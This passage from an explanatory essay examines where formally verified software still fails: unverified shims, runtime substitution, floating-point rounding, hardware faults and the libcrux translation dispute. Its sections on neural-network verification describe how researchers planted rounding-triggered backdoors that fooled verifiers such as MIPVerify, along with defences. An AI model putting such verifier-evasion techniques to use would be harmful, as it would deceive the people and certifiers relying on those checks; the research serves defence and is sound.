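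PK also tests specifications by damaging the program at random and running the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. This method can rediscover the duplicate-request problem in IronFleet, but the average number of attempts for three functions was 18, 377 and 8,015. A developer also has to tell the tool which functions to damage.

The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the stack overflow, the interrupted verification and the useless assertion. The team built it from these same 16 bugs, so this result does not show how well it would do on a system nobody has examined.

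The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the team missed. The team also excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, which together make up most of the TCB. The slides correctly emphasise that the bugs lay in a tiny fraction of the TCB, but we can't conclude from this that the rest is safer than the shims.

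### lean-zip

A more recent case involves code and proofs that AI wrote. lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib in Lean. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Leonardo de Moura, explains that his colleague Kim Morrison ran the experiment with Claude, a general-purpose AI model, and gave it minimal guidance. Claude wrote a readable implementation, ran it against zlib's existing tests, which it passed, and then proved theorems about it. The main one, in ordinary notation, is

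decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, or one gigabyte. De Moura explains that the size limit is an artefact of the proof. Claude gave its functions "fuel", a counter that runs down so that they are certain to stop, and chose a limit that was large enough to finish the proof. The version on the later slides from Lean replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

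The theorem is useful, but it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. A file from an untrusted source may be one that no correct compressor would produce. The theorem also doesn't require compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Compatibility with zlib needs other evidence, such as the tests.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a programmer had Claude attack lean-zip, a verified library. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found no memory errors in the code generated from lean-zip's Lean source.

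That result is impressive for software that parses compressed files, because C programs that do this have a poor record. Some of it is due to Lean rather than the theorem, since Lean already rules out most memory errors in ordinary code. The number of executions is also weak evidence for the theorem itself, because the fuzzing tested for crashes, and a decompressor can return the wrong data without crashing.

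Claude did find two bugs. The more serious one was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. Lean declares a function for reading from a file, and the runtime supplies the code. To create an array with room for n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, where the 24 bytes are for a header. On a 64-bit machine, if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then has a 23-byte block, too small even for the header, and reads the file into it as though there were room for n bytes. A ZIP file of 156 bytes is enough to trigger this if its header gives 2⁶⁴ − 1 as the size of the compressed data. Any Lean program that let a user choose the size of a read could have had the same problem.

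The second bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which took the size from the ZIP header and requested that much memory without checking the file's length. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop, so an attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. The article describes the code under test as purely verified, but later explains that no theorems were ever proved about the archive parser.

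Lean's developers fixed the runtime within days. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), the runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it allocates memory this way, and the offending read causes an out-of-memory error. The malicious size therefore no longer corrupts memory, but it can still stop the program unless the parser rejects it first.

Some readers objected to the article's title. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, ctmnt said that the author had found no errors in the proved code. danparsonson said the title strongly implied a flaw in the proof, and asked whether a bug in the operating system or the hardware would count against Lean too. The author, posting as gopiandcode, answered that the whole binary is a fair target, since someone can lose their bitcoins to a buffer overflow even if it is in the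 runtime. The parser bug was in lean-zip itself rather than in the runtime.

Both sides have a point. The proof was fine, and a reader who took the title to mean otherwise was misled. But people run the compiled program, and some of the publicity for lean-zip claimed much more than the theorem established. Two weeks before the fix, a slide from de Moura's lecture *Lean* (2026) read "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." At the time, the theorem excluded inputs of a gigabyte or more, and it had never covered the archive parser, so readers of that slide had good reason to want the article. The dispute was not about a flaw in Lean's kernel, which the fuzzing didn't test. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* also credits a kiranandcode, apparently the author of the fuzzing article, for the kernel bug that Ramana Kumar found that July.

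### A file system that lost data

FSCQ is a file system whose developers proved in Rocq that it doesn't lose data it has guaranteed to keep, no matter when the computer crashes. They extracted the verified code to Haskell. Additional, unverified Haskell code connects it to FUSE, the Linux mechanism that lets an ordinary program act as a file system.

In 2018 researchers tested FSCQ with CrashMonkey, a tool that records what a file system writes to disk, reconstructs the disk as it would look after a crash, and checks whether the files are intact. They tried about 300 short sequences of operations, and one lost data. That sequence writes 4 kilobytes to a file and saves them, adds another 4 kilobytes, and calls fdatasync, which is supposed to force a file's data onto the disk. After a crash at that point, the recovered file was 4 kilobytes long instead of 8.

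The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that links FSCQ's Haskell to C. The developers acknowledged and fixed the bug. The same layer had other bugs. MIT's course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* mention subtle problems in how FSCQ's Haskell code interacted with FUSE, and a case in which that code called the wrong extracted function.

### Where the bugs gather

Fonseca and colleagues explain why bugs collect at the boundary. Verified code can violate its specification only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first, whereas one mistake is enough in a shim. Each of the three systems also had its own custom shim, so few people had used the code. I/O is difficult in any case, and unverified systems probably have similar bugs in the same places.

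Other projects fit this pattern. Unverified wrappers caused problems in the cryptographic library libcrux. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) reports that a test caught the compiler using a register that macOS reserves. A model of the hardware would not obviously include that restriction.

These cases don't show that most bugs in verified software are in shims. The systems are not a random sample, and people who test verified software look at the boundary because they expect to find bugs there. Nobody has compared the number of bugs per thousand lines in shims with the number in the runtime or the operating system, and the overflow in Lean's runtime shows that the deeper layers have bugs too. A buyer would want to know whether a verified product has fewer bugs overall than a well-tested ordinary one, but three distributed systems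 and a compression library can't show that either.

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and no bugs were found in its shim. This suggests that a smaller shim has fewer bugs, but IronFleet is one system, built by a different team with different tools, so the size of its shim may not be the reason. Removing all the unverified code also doesn't remove every bug. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines AI-written Rust programs that ship with no unverified glue, and some of the fully verified ones still fail hidden tests because of errors in their specifications.

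### Proving the whole binary

One way to deal with foreign functions is to include them in the proof. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. It starts from a fuzz harness, a short program that developers write to feed random inputs to their library. OSS-Verify compiles the harness, the library and everything they link to into a single binary. A Claude agent then proves in Rocq that the binary never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The agent has done this for harnesses from 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs in the process.

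Such a proof would expose a runtime bug like Lean's, because the allocator is part of the verified binary. The proof still relies on assumed specifications, but these now describe the processor and the operating system. It covers every response that the model of Linux allows, so its guarantees depend on the accuracy of that model, which currently describes only single-threaded programs.

The proof still doesn't cover the library's other callers. Lim and colleagues describe a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once and stops, and the proof succeeds. But the library has a bug. It limits each read to the total size of the block instead of the amount that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read starts at position 40, where only 24 bytes are left, but still copies 40 bytes, including 16 from beyond the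 end of the block.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with one that can turn its input into any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof covers every caller that follows the library's rules. They first use AI agents to extract those rules from the code and documentation, then check the results by hand. The proofs will be harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long and the library's state carries over from one call to the next. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge for others to prove.

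## Runtime substitution: different numbers, data layouts and hardware

Runtime substitution occurs when the compiler, runtime, loader or processor replaces part of a program without the programmer requesting it. It can make a program run differently from its model even if the program has no overrides or foreign functions. Reviewers cannot find these substitutions by searching the source code, as they can with overrides, and the same program may undergo different substitutions on different machines.

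Whether a substitution counts as an override sometimes depends on whose code is meant. The developers of Lean's core library wrote the instruction that connects natural-number addition to fast C code, so for them it is an override. But someone who writes a + b in their own program gave no such instruction and may not know it exists.

### Integers, arrays and libraries

Every substitution relies on the replacement giving the same results as the logical definition. For large whole numbers, Lean relies on the C library GMP to return the same sums, products and quotients as the logical definitions. Lean contains no proof that it does. Proof checking depends on this assumption as well as compiled programs, because Lean's kernel also uses GMP. In *Way to turn off integer optimisations?*, a discussion that Mr Proof (2025) started, Robin Arnez lists 15 functions on natural numbers that the kernel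 evaluates in optimised form, usually through GMP.

Violeta Hernández asked in the same discussion whether "GMP is correct" is an axiom of Lean. It is close to one, although it never appears in a theorem's list of axioms. Henrik Böving answered that a flaw in GMP might let Lean's own kernel accept a proof of a false statement, but that a kernel with different arithmetic could detect the error. The checker nanoda, for example, uses a Rust library that shares no code with GMP. Carneiro's checker would help less because it calls the same fast arithmetic as Lean's kernel. People can recheck a proof with a different arithmetic library, but a server that calculates a customer's bill normally has only one, so there is no second result to check against.

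Arrays rely on a different assumption, that overwriting an array gives the same results as changing a copy. This holds only if the compiler's reference counts are right, which Lean's developers have not proved. If a count is too low, setting the first element of a copy of [1, 2, 3] to 9 also changes the original, so a theorem that the original begins with 1 is false of the running program. The kernel is unaffected in this case. Arnez explains that fast array access exists only at run time, and that the kernel takes time proportional to the array's length.

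Some libraries contain several versions of a function and choose one at run time to suit the processor. This assumes that all versions return the same result for every input. A proof about one version doesn't cover the others, and tests on a developer's laptop may run only one of them. A bug can therefore survive in fallback code for particular processors, as one did in the verified library libcrux. Other software times several versions and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports one such search on three models of GPU, the graphics processors that run most large neural networks. The search chose the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine shapes, because measurement noise decided between versions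 that were almost equally fast.

A shared library can change after the program that uses it is installed. The program names the library it needs, and the loader supplies whatever version is on the machine when the program runs. People assume that a new version meets every specification the old one met, but usually nobody proves it. For mathematical functions such as tanh, even equal results aren't guaranteed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that the behaviour of C's standard mathematical functions depends on the implementation. The documentation of one library, musl, guarantees correct rounding for 32-bit square roots but only small errors for most other functions. Correct rounding permits exactly one answer, so two correctly rounded libraries must agree. CORE-MATH aims for correct rounding and uses formally verified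 algorithms, but it has no square root.

### The order of a sum

With floating-point numbers, the convenient equality is false. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, and the processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, use a sum of three terms to show the effect:

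(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020

Neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 to 10²⁰ changes nothing.

Neural networks consist mostly of long sums of weights times inputs. Over the real numbers the order of addition is irrelevant, so libraries pick whichever order is fastest. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains how the choice can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server happens to process together. If a GPU has a single row of four numbers to add, it may split the row between two processing units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, it can keep both units busy by giving each one whole rows, and it then computes each row as ((a + b) + c) + d. For the numbers 10²⁰, 0, −10²⁰ and 2020, the first method returns 0 and the second returns 2020.

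Ordinary networks rarely add such extreme numbers, and the results usually differ only in the last digits. But a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and a language model often picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one). If the top two are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is picked. A language model chooses each later token based on the earlier ones, so one changed token can lead to a very different answer.

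On a busy server, the same prompt can produce different completions because the batch it is processed in depends on what other people send. In a test described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time, which counts against the GPU's parallelism as the cause. A forum summary of this work reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt, with all random choice switched off, produced 80 different completions. After the company, an AI developer, made the order of its sums independent of the batch, all 1,000 were identical.

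Changing the hardware can also change the answer. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through NVIDIA's own library on three GPU models, and none of the seven produced the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. The order of operations is only part of the cause. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have tensor cores, special units for multiplying matrices, whose internal rounding is undocumented and varies between generations. By default, 32-bit multiplication often runs in a version that first rounds the inputs to a 10-bit significand, even though the program's text doesn't specify this rounding.

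Some apparent hardware differences have more ordinary causes. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so runs on different days started from different prompts. This looked just like a difference between GPUs until they held the date constant.

### Attacks on verified networks

These small differences matter for proofs about networks. The most common theorem is that the network is robust around a given image x, meaning that it puts every image within some fixed distance ε of x in the same class as x. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, provided it has exact arithmetic and enough time. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and many also do their own calculations in floating point.

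Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, set out to find images that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, wrongly certified. They trained one network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and another on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and took 32 test images for each. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
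2. Use MIPVerify to find a permitted variation of that image that comes very close to changing class.
3. Make random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels, on a scale where 1 is full brightness, and keep those that shrink the correct class's lead until rounding errors tip the result.

They tried this against five ways of computing the network's convolutions (its main image-processing step) in the PyTorch library, for a total of 320 cases. They succeeded in 82, of which 66 involved CIFAR-10. Winograd, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

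The attack needs images at the very edge of what the verifier will certify, and few photographs are that close to it. Jia and Rinard nevertheless reject adding a small safety margin, such as verifying for a distance of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nobody has shown how large the numerical error can be, and an attacker who designs the network can enlarge it. They demonstrated the second point on CROWN, a verifier whose cautious approximations already leave some margin. CROWN did not certify any of their darkened MNIST images, but it wrongly certified a network they had designed for the attack.

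Zombori and colleagues also designed their own networks, using a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify passes the problem to a separate solver, which may instead compute ω + 1 − ω and get 0. The neuron therefore acts as a switch that works in the deployed network but is always off in the verifier's calculation. Zombori and colleagues tested 500 values of one parameter with 17 values of ω, using three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

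They then built the switch into a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel, which is black in every MNIST test image, is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify reported that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same figure as for the original network. The true figure is 100%, because brightening the top-left pixel within that limit is enough to change the network's answer.

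Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a conspicuous weight of 10¹⁷ by spreading it over many layers. With 50 layers and ω = 2⁵⁴, the average weight is only about 2, and more than 95% of such networks still fooled all three solvers. Their defence randomly changes every weight by up to a billionth of its value. Accuracy stays at 98.11%, but the two huge weights no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than the 1. This permanently disables the backdoor about half the time. In a perturbed network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3% of test images. The defence is easy to apply and worth using, though Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get past it.

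*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a later kind of backdoor that is triggered by the environment the network runs in, such as the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic, rather than by a special input. Such a network can behave well in a customer's tests but badly on the machine where the customer deploys it. Even an error-free verifier doesn't help, because it models an arithmetic that neither machine uses.

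Murray, who also co-wrote *BP*, attacked a certifier with much stronger correctness guarantees than MIPVerify. Its code is formally verified, and it calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. But it assumes that the network makes no rounding errors either. For three ordinarily trained networks, he searched for certified test images that had a differently classified image within the standard distance, and found none.

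Murray then added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers use up most of the available digits, causing rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

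So rounding is a minor worry for people who verify networks they trained themselves in 32-bit arithmetic, but a serious one for an authority that certifies networks other people submit, which is the use Zombori and colleagues had in mind.

### Adding the rounding error to the proof

Rounding errors have known limits, so a prover can include them. Under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, the result of each operation is the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size. For 32-bit numbers u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If no number gets too large for the format, a sum of n products w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is wrong by at most

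((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

plus a tiny term for results very close to zero. When nu is small, the first factor is roughly nu. This limit holds for every order of addition, so the prover doesn't have to know which order the hardware uses.

Murray carries this bound through all the layers of a network. Let m be the margin, the winning class's lead over a rival when the network processes x, and let L limit how fast the margin can change with distance. A certifier that ignores rounding requires m > L·ε. Murray requires

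m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x and E₂ bounds it at every image within ε. He needs both because L applies only to the real-number network. The argument therefore goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, from there to the exact margin at a nearby x′, and finally to the computed margin at x′.

The price is that some robust inputs no longer get a certificate. Murray reduces the loss by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring how far the 32-bit results stray. His tests covered images, handwritten characters (EMNIST) and particle-physics data (HIGGS):

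| Test set | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, including rounding | Certified, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task rather than the network's size, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture. The error bounds grow with the size of the input vector, which is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST. An older tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding, but its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks Murray compared.

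Precision affects the number of certificates lost to rounding even more than the task does. In 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, so nu is 1.5 and the possible error is larger than the sum. Murray's method certified nothing at 16 bits on any network. Many language models run in 16-bit formats, though accelerators often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits, which loses less precision. Murray leaves modelling this to future work.

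An unknown order of execution defeats a verifier that tries to reproduce the exact bits because, as Zombori and colleagues note, a parallel sum can have exponentially many orders and the verifier would have to cover them all. Even with a known order, exact reasoning is hard. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C. On average the tools got 11% right and 3% wrong, and gave no verdict on the rest. One of the properties tested concerned SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.00000286, because the denominator is rounded up.

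Murray's bound holds under any reordering but not under every substitution. It doesn't cover the Winograd algorithm, which calculates a convolution by a different formula; tensor cores, which don't follow the rounding rules he assumes; or fused operators, in which a library merges several steps into one. For his own tests he ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor, and he avoided Google's TensorFlow because it replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. He has extended the theory to that behaviour, but only on paper. The project also has its own gap between verified theory and running code, because Rocq checked the theory but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates.

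Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding error instead of bounding it. If every input to a layer is a multiple of some step s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is off by less than half of s₀s₁, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer, whatever order the hardware added the terms in. Binarised networks, whose values take only two levels, are an extreme case, and verifiers for them can be both sound and complete. However, developers must design and train the network this way, and in 2020 far less work existed on training robust networks of this kind.

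### Making execution repeatable

Engineers who run language models mostly want repeated runs to give the same answer, whether or not anything has been proved about it. One method is to fix the order of every sum regardless of the batch. Zhao and colleagues found that this increased the time for one step of text generation for 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their system, CoRun, pads each batch to a constant size so that the fast code always makes the same choices, and takes 32.6 milliseconds. In *LLM-42* (2026), as Cooper and colleagues summarise it, the server generates text the fast way, periodically replays it with sums in a fixed order, and goes back if the results differ.

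CoRun's guarantee applies only while the GPU model, software version, number format and division of work between GPUs stay the same. Cooper and colleagues remove the dependence on the GPU model for a network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Their code avoids tensor cores, uses only operations whose results IEEE 754 specifies to the last bit, and derives the order of each sum from the shape of the matrices. The code produced identical bits on all three GPU models tested. The results of other parts of the network, such as attention, could still vary.

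A repeatable network can still misclassify the same nearby image every time, but repeatability makes checking easier. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the model, code and device are fixed, an auditor can rerun a request and check that the output matches exactly. Repeatability also helps with proofs, because code restricted to standard operations satisfies much of what Murray's theorem assumes about rounding. However, Murray's networks are far smaller than a language model and contain none of its more complicated functions.

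### Hardware that departs from its model

Rounding follows a published standard, but attackers have found ways to make processors deviate from their instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. Proofs about machine code also assume that the processor obeys this definition.

Rowhammer works because memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, which rapid accesses to neighbouring rows can disturb. The attacking program can therefore flip bits in rows it never writes to and may not have permission to write to. A small error term, such as Murray uses for rounding, cannot account for these flips, because flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 changes it to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

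Böhme explains such attacks with the weird machine, an idea from security research. A physical computer can enter "weird" states that correspond to no state of the model. Refinement requires every concrete step to match an abstract one, so the theorem no longer restricts what the computer does once it enters a weird state. An attacker tries to push the program into a useful weird state, and the attacker's input then works like a program for an unintended machine.

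Spectre is subtler because the registers and main memory can stay exactly as the model predicts. Take a piece of trusted code that reads element i of an array only if i is less than the array's length. A typical attack goes like this:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid values of i, so the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies an i that points to a secret byte outside the array. While the check is still pending, the processor reads the byte and uses it to select an entry in a second table.
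3. The check fails and the processor discards the results.
4. The selected table entry remains in the cache, a small fast memory. The attacker times accesses to the table, sees which entry loads quickly, and so learns the secret byte.

An instruction-set model normally has no cache or clock, so it cannot represent this leak. Spectre therefore did not invalidate seL4's confidentiality theorem, but an operator who relied on seL4 to keep two customers' secrets apart still needed another defence.

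Simpler processors can also behave differently from their models. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues identified nine assumptions behind the guarantees of Sancus and VRASED, two security architectures for small embedded devices that came with proofs, and showed how to exploit each one. One assumption was that a certain set of wires carries the full memory address. The wire-level proofs by Athalye and colleagues leave less room for such mismatches, but they still treat the circuit as purely digital, so they wouldn't rule out a bit that flips because its charge leaked away.

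## Translating existing code into logic: the dispute over libcrux

Extraction generates a program from a definition in a proof assistant. Most software is already written in ordinary programming languages, though, and its developers want to keep it there. To verify it, engineers can use a tool to translate the program into a logical model, then prove theorems about the model. Users still run the original program, so a mistake in the translation can't add a bug to it. But the mistake can hide a bug, because the theorems are then about a slightly different program.

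The company Cryspen used this method for parts of libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal. In February 2026 a dispute began over bugs in the library and over what Cryspen had meant by calling it formally verified.

### How hax turns Rust into F*

Cryspen's translator is called hax. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, an article by hax's main critics, describes its three stages:

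1. A frontend hooks into the Rust compiler and exports THIR, an intermediate form in which the compiler has worked out every type but which still resembles the source.
2. An engine written in OCaml rewrites the program in 35 phases. Each phase removes a language feature, such as mutable variables, references or loops.
3. A backend prints the result as F*.

Suppose a Rust loop sums an array by updating a variable called total. After the second stage, a function takes the old total and an element and returns the new total, without modifying any variable. A library function applies it to each element in turn.

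The translation must also account for arithmetic overflow. For example, when a Rust function adds 10 to a one-byte number x, hax translates x into an F* integer from 0 to 255 and the plus sign into an addition that requires a proof that the result fits in that range. F* therefore rejects the function until the programmer adds the precondition that x is at most 245. A programmer who wants the number to wrap around writes wrapping_add in Rust, which hax translates as modular addition.

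Programmers write such preconditions, and postconditions on results, as annotations in the Rust code. Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications*, used them on Sandwich, a library that sets up secure connections through OpenSSL. One precondition allows the program to set a minimum protocol version only if the user configured that version. The team first had to extend hax, which could not handle "return" inside nested conditions or loops. It then translated about 1,500 lines of Rust into 2,500 lines of F*, and F* proved all the properties in a few seconds.

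Aeneas, another translator, starts from MIR, a later and simpler form of the program inside the Rust compiler. According to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), a tool called Charon converts the program, and Aeneas then produces a Lean function with three outcomes: ok with a value, fail if the program panics (stops with an error), and div if it never finishes. For the function that adds 10, an input of 100 gives ok with 110, and 250 gives fail. The Lean model doesn't have to describe memory, because Aeneas relies on Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that prevents one piece of code from changing data while another is using it.

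Hax and Aeneas share components. Blaudeau, who works on hax, explained in a forum discussion (Butterley and Blaudeau, 2025) that Aeneas uses hax's frontend. According to Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026), hax's new Lean backend also runs Charon and Aeneas. Translations to F* still go through the older engine.

### Why trust the translation?

F* checks that the translation of a Rust program meets its specification. This result applies to the Rust program only if the program refines its translation, so the guarantee depends on the translation preserving meaning. *RustyDL* (2026) calls this kind of translation "highly non-trivial" and proposes a logic for reasoning about Rust source directly. That removes the translator from the trusted computing base, although users must still trust that the logic's rules match what Rust does.

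Nobody has proved that hax preserves meaning. Its engine checks that each phase's output has the right form, for instance that no loops remain, but not that the output computes the same thing as the input. Users must also trust the F* libraries that describe Rust's built-in operations. Symbolic Software counts 113 operations that these libraries declare without defining, about 19% of the model of integers.

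The evidence that hax translates code correctly comes mostly from testing and experience. Cryspen writes models of Rust's core library in Rust, so its developers can test them before translating them for the proof assistants. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline* reports work that used hax only for pure functions with bounded loops, where its translation is reliable. Symbolic Software agrees that hax gives "genuine verification" for such code.

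### Nine bugs in unverified code

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software. In May 2026, three months after the paper first appeared, the firm released *hpke-ng* (2026), a competitor to hpke-rs. He therefore had an interest in the outcome, but the bugs are in code that anyone can inspect. His later texts attribute the libraries to CE Labs, a spin-off that Cryspen announced that June in *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

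Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, reported the first bug in November 2025, before the dispute. He found that libcrux produced different public keys from the same seed on two kinds of Arm machine. The affected code implemented ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA and its companion ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret key, both use the hash function SHA-3 to expand short seeds.

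Some Arm processors have special instructions for SHA-3. On others, libcrux used a handwritten fallback that passed the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's security advisory page *libcrux-ml-dsa*, this corrupted SHA-3's output and led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. A proof that assumes the special instructions work correctly does not cover machines that run the fallback.

The endianness bug affected Signal's users. Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing a conversation's keys, handles ML-KEM's public keys and ciphertexts in parts, and Cryspen built a new interface for this. A computer can store a two-byte number with either byte first, and libcrux's versions for different processors used different orders. For example, the largest number in ML-KEM's arithmetic, 3,328, consists of the bytes 13 and 0, and code that reads them in the wrong order gets 13. Red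 Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, reports that messages failed to decrypt on several operating systems until a fix arrived.

The bug in hpke-rs resembles the overflow of the one-byte counter. The library numbered messages with a 32-bit counter, and its overflow check compared the counter with a value it could never reach. After about 4.3 billion messages in one session, the counter silently returned to zero in release builds, the optimised versions that users run (Symbolic Software, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, 2026). The library then reused nonces, numbers that must never repeat with the same key, so an attacker could read or forge messages. The fix took one line of code, though few sessions are long enough to trigger the bug.

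Two more bugs were in ML-DSA's signature verification. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) shows that libcrux doubled one term when calculating this limit and got 262,066. Those numbers can't exceed 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Honest signers stay below the proper limit, but a malicious signer could produce a signature that libcrux accepted and other software rejected.

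The other verification bug was in a loop that checked the previous row's count instead of the current row's, so it never checked the last row's. A developer had rewritten this loop to avoid a bug in Eurydice, another translation tool in the project. Symbolic Software thinks the rewrite made the mistake harder to spot, but doesn't know whether the mistake was already there. Cryspen merged fixes for both verification bugs on 4 March 2026.

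Kobeissi describes all thirteen vulnerabilities as having "escaped formal verification". The phrase is a bit misleading for these nine, since nobody had proved anything about the code that contained them.

### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He argues that large verified components stay free of bugs, while bugs keep appearing in the unverified code around them. His main example is HACL*, the F* library he helped to create. It has 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines are stubs, small pieces of unverified C for things such as byte order.

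In the nine years HACL* has been in use, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, which make up just over 1% of the resulting code. Bhargavan doesn't say how many stub bugs there were, and he isn't a neutral source, but the pattern matches what Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems. HACL* code runs in Firefox and Linux, so many people have had a chance to find mistakes.

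Bhargavan also described the limits of the guarantee. Users must trust F*, hax, the Rust compiler and any unverified code, and not all of libcrux is verified. He took the blame for the SHA-3 fallback, which he had written and which never ran on the modern Arm machines he tested. He said another bug was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code, but he did not mention the counter in hpke-rs. He then wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

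### Four errors in specifications and proofs

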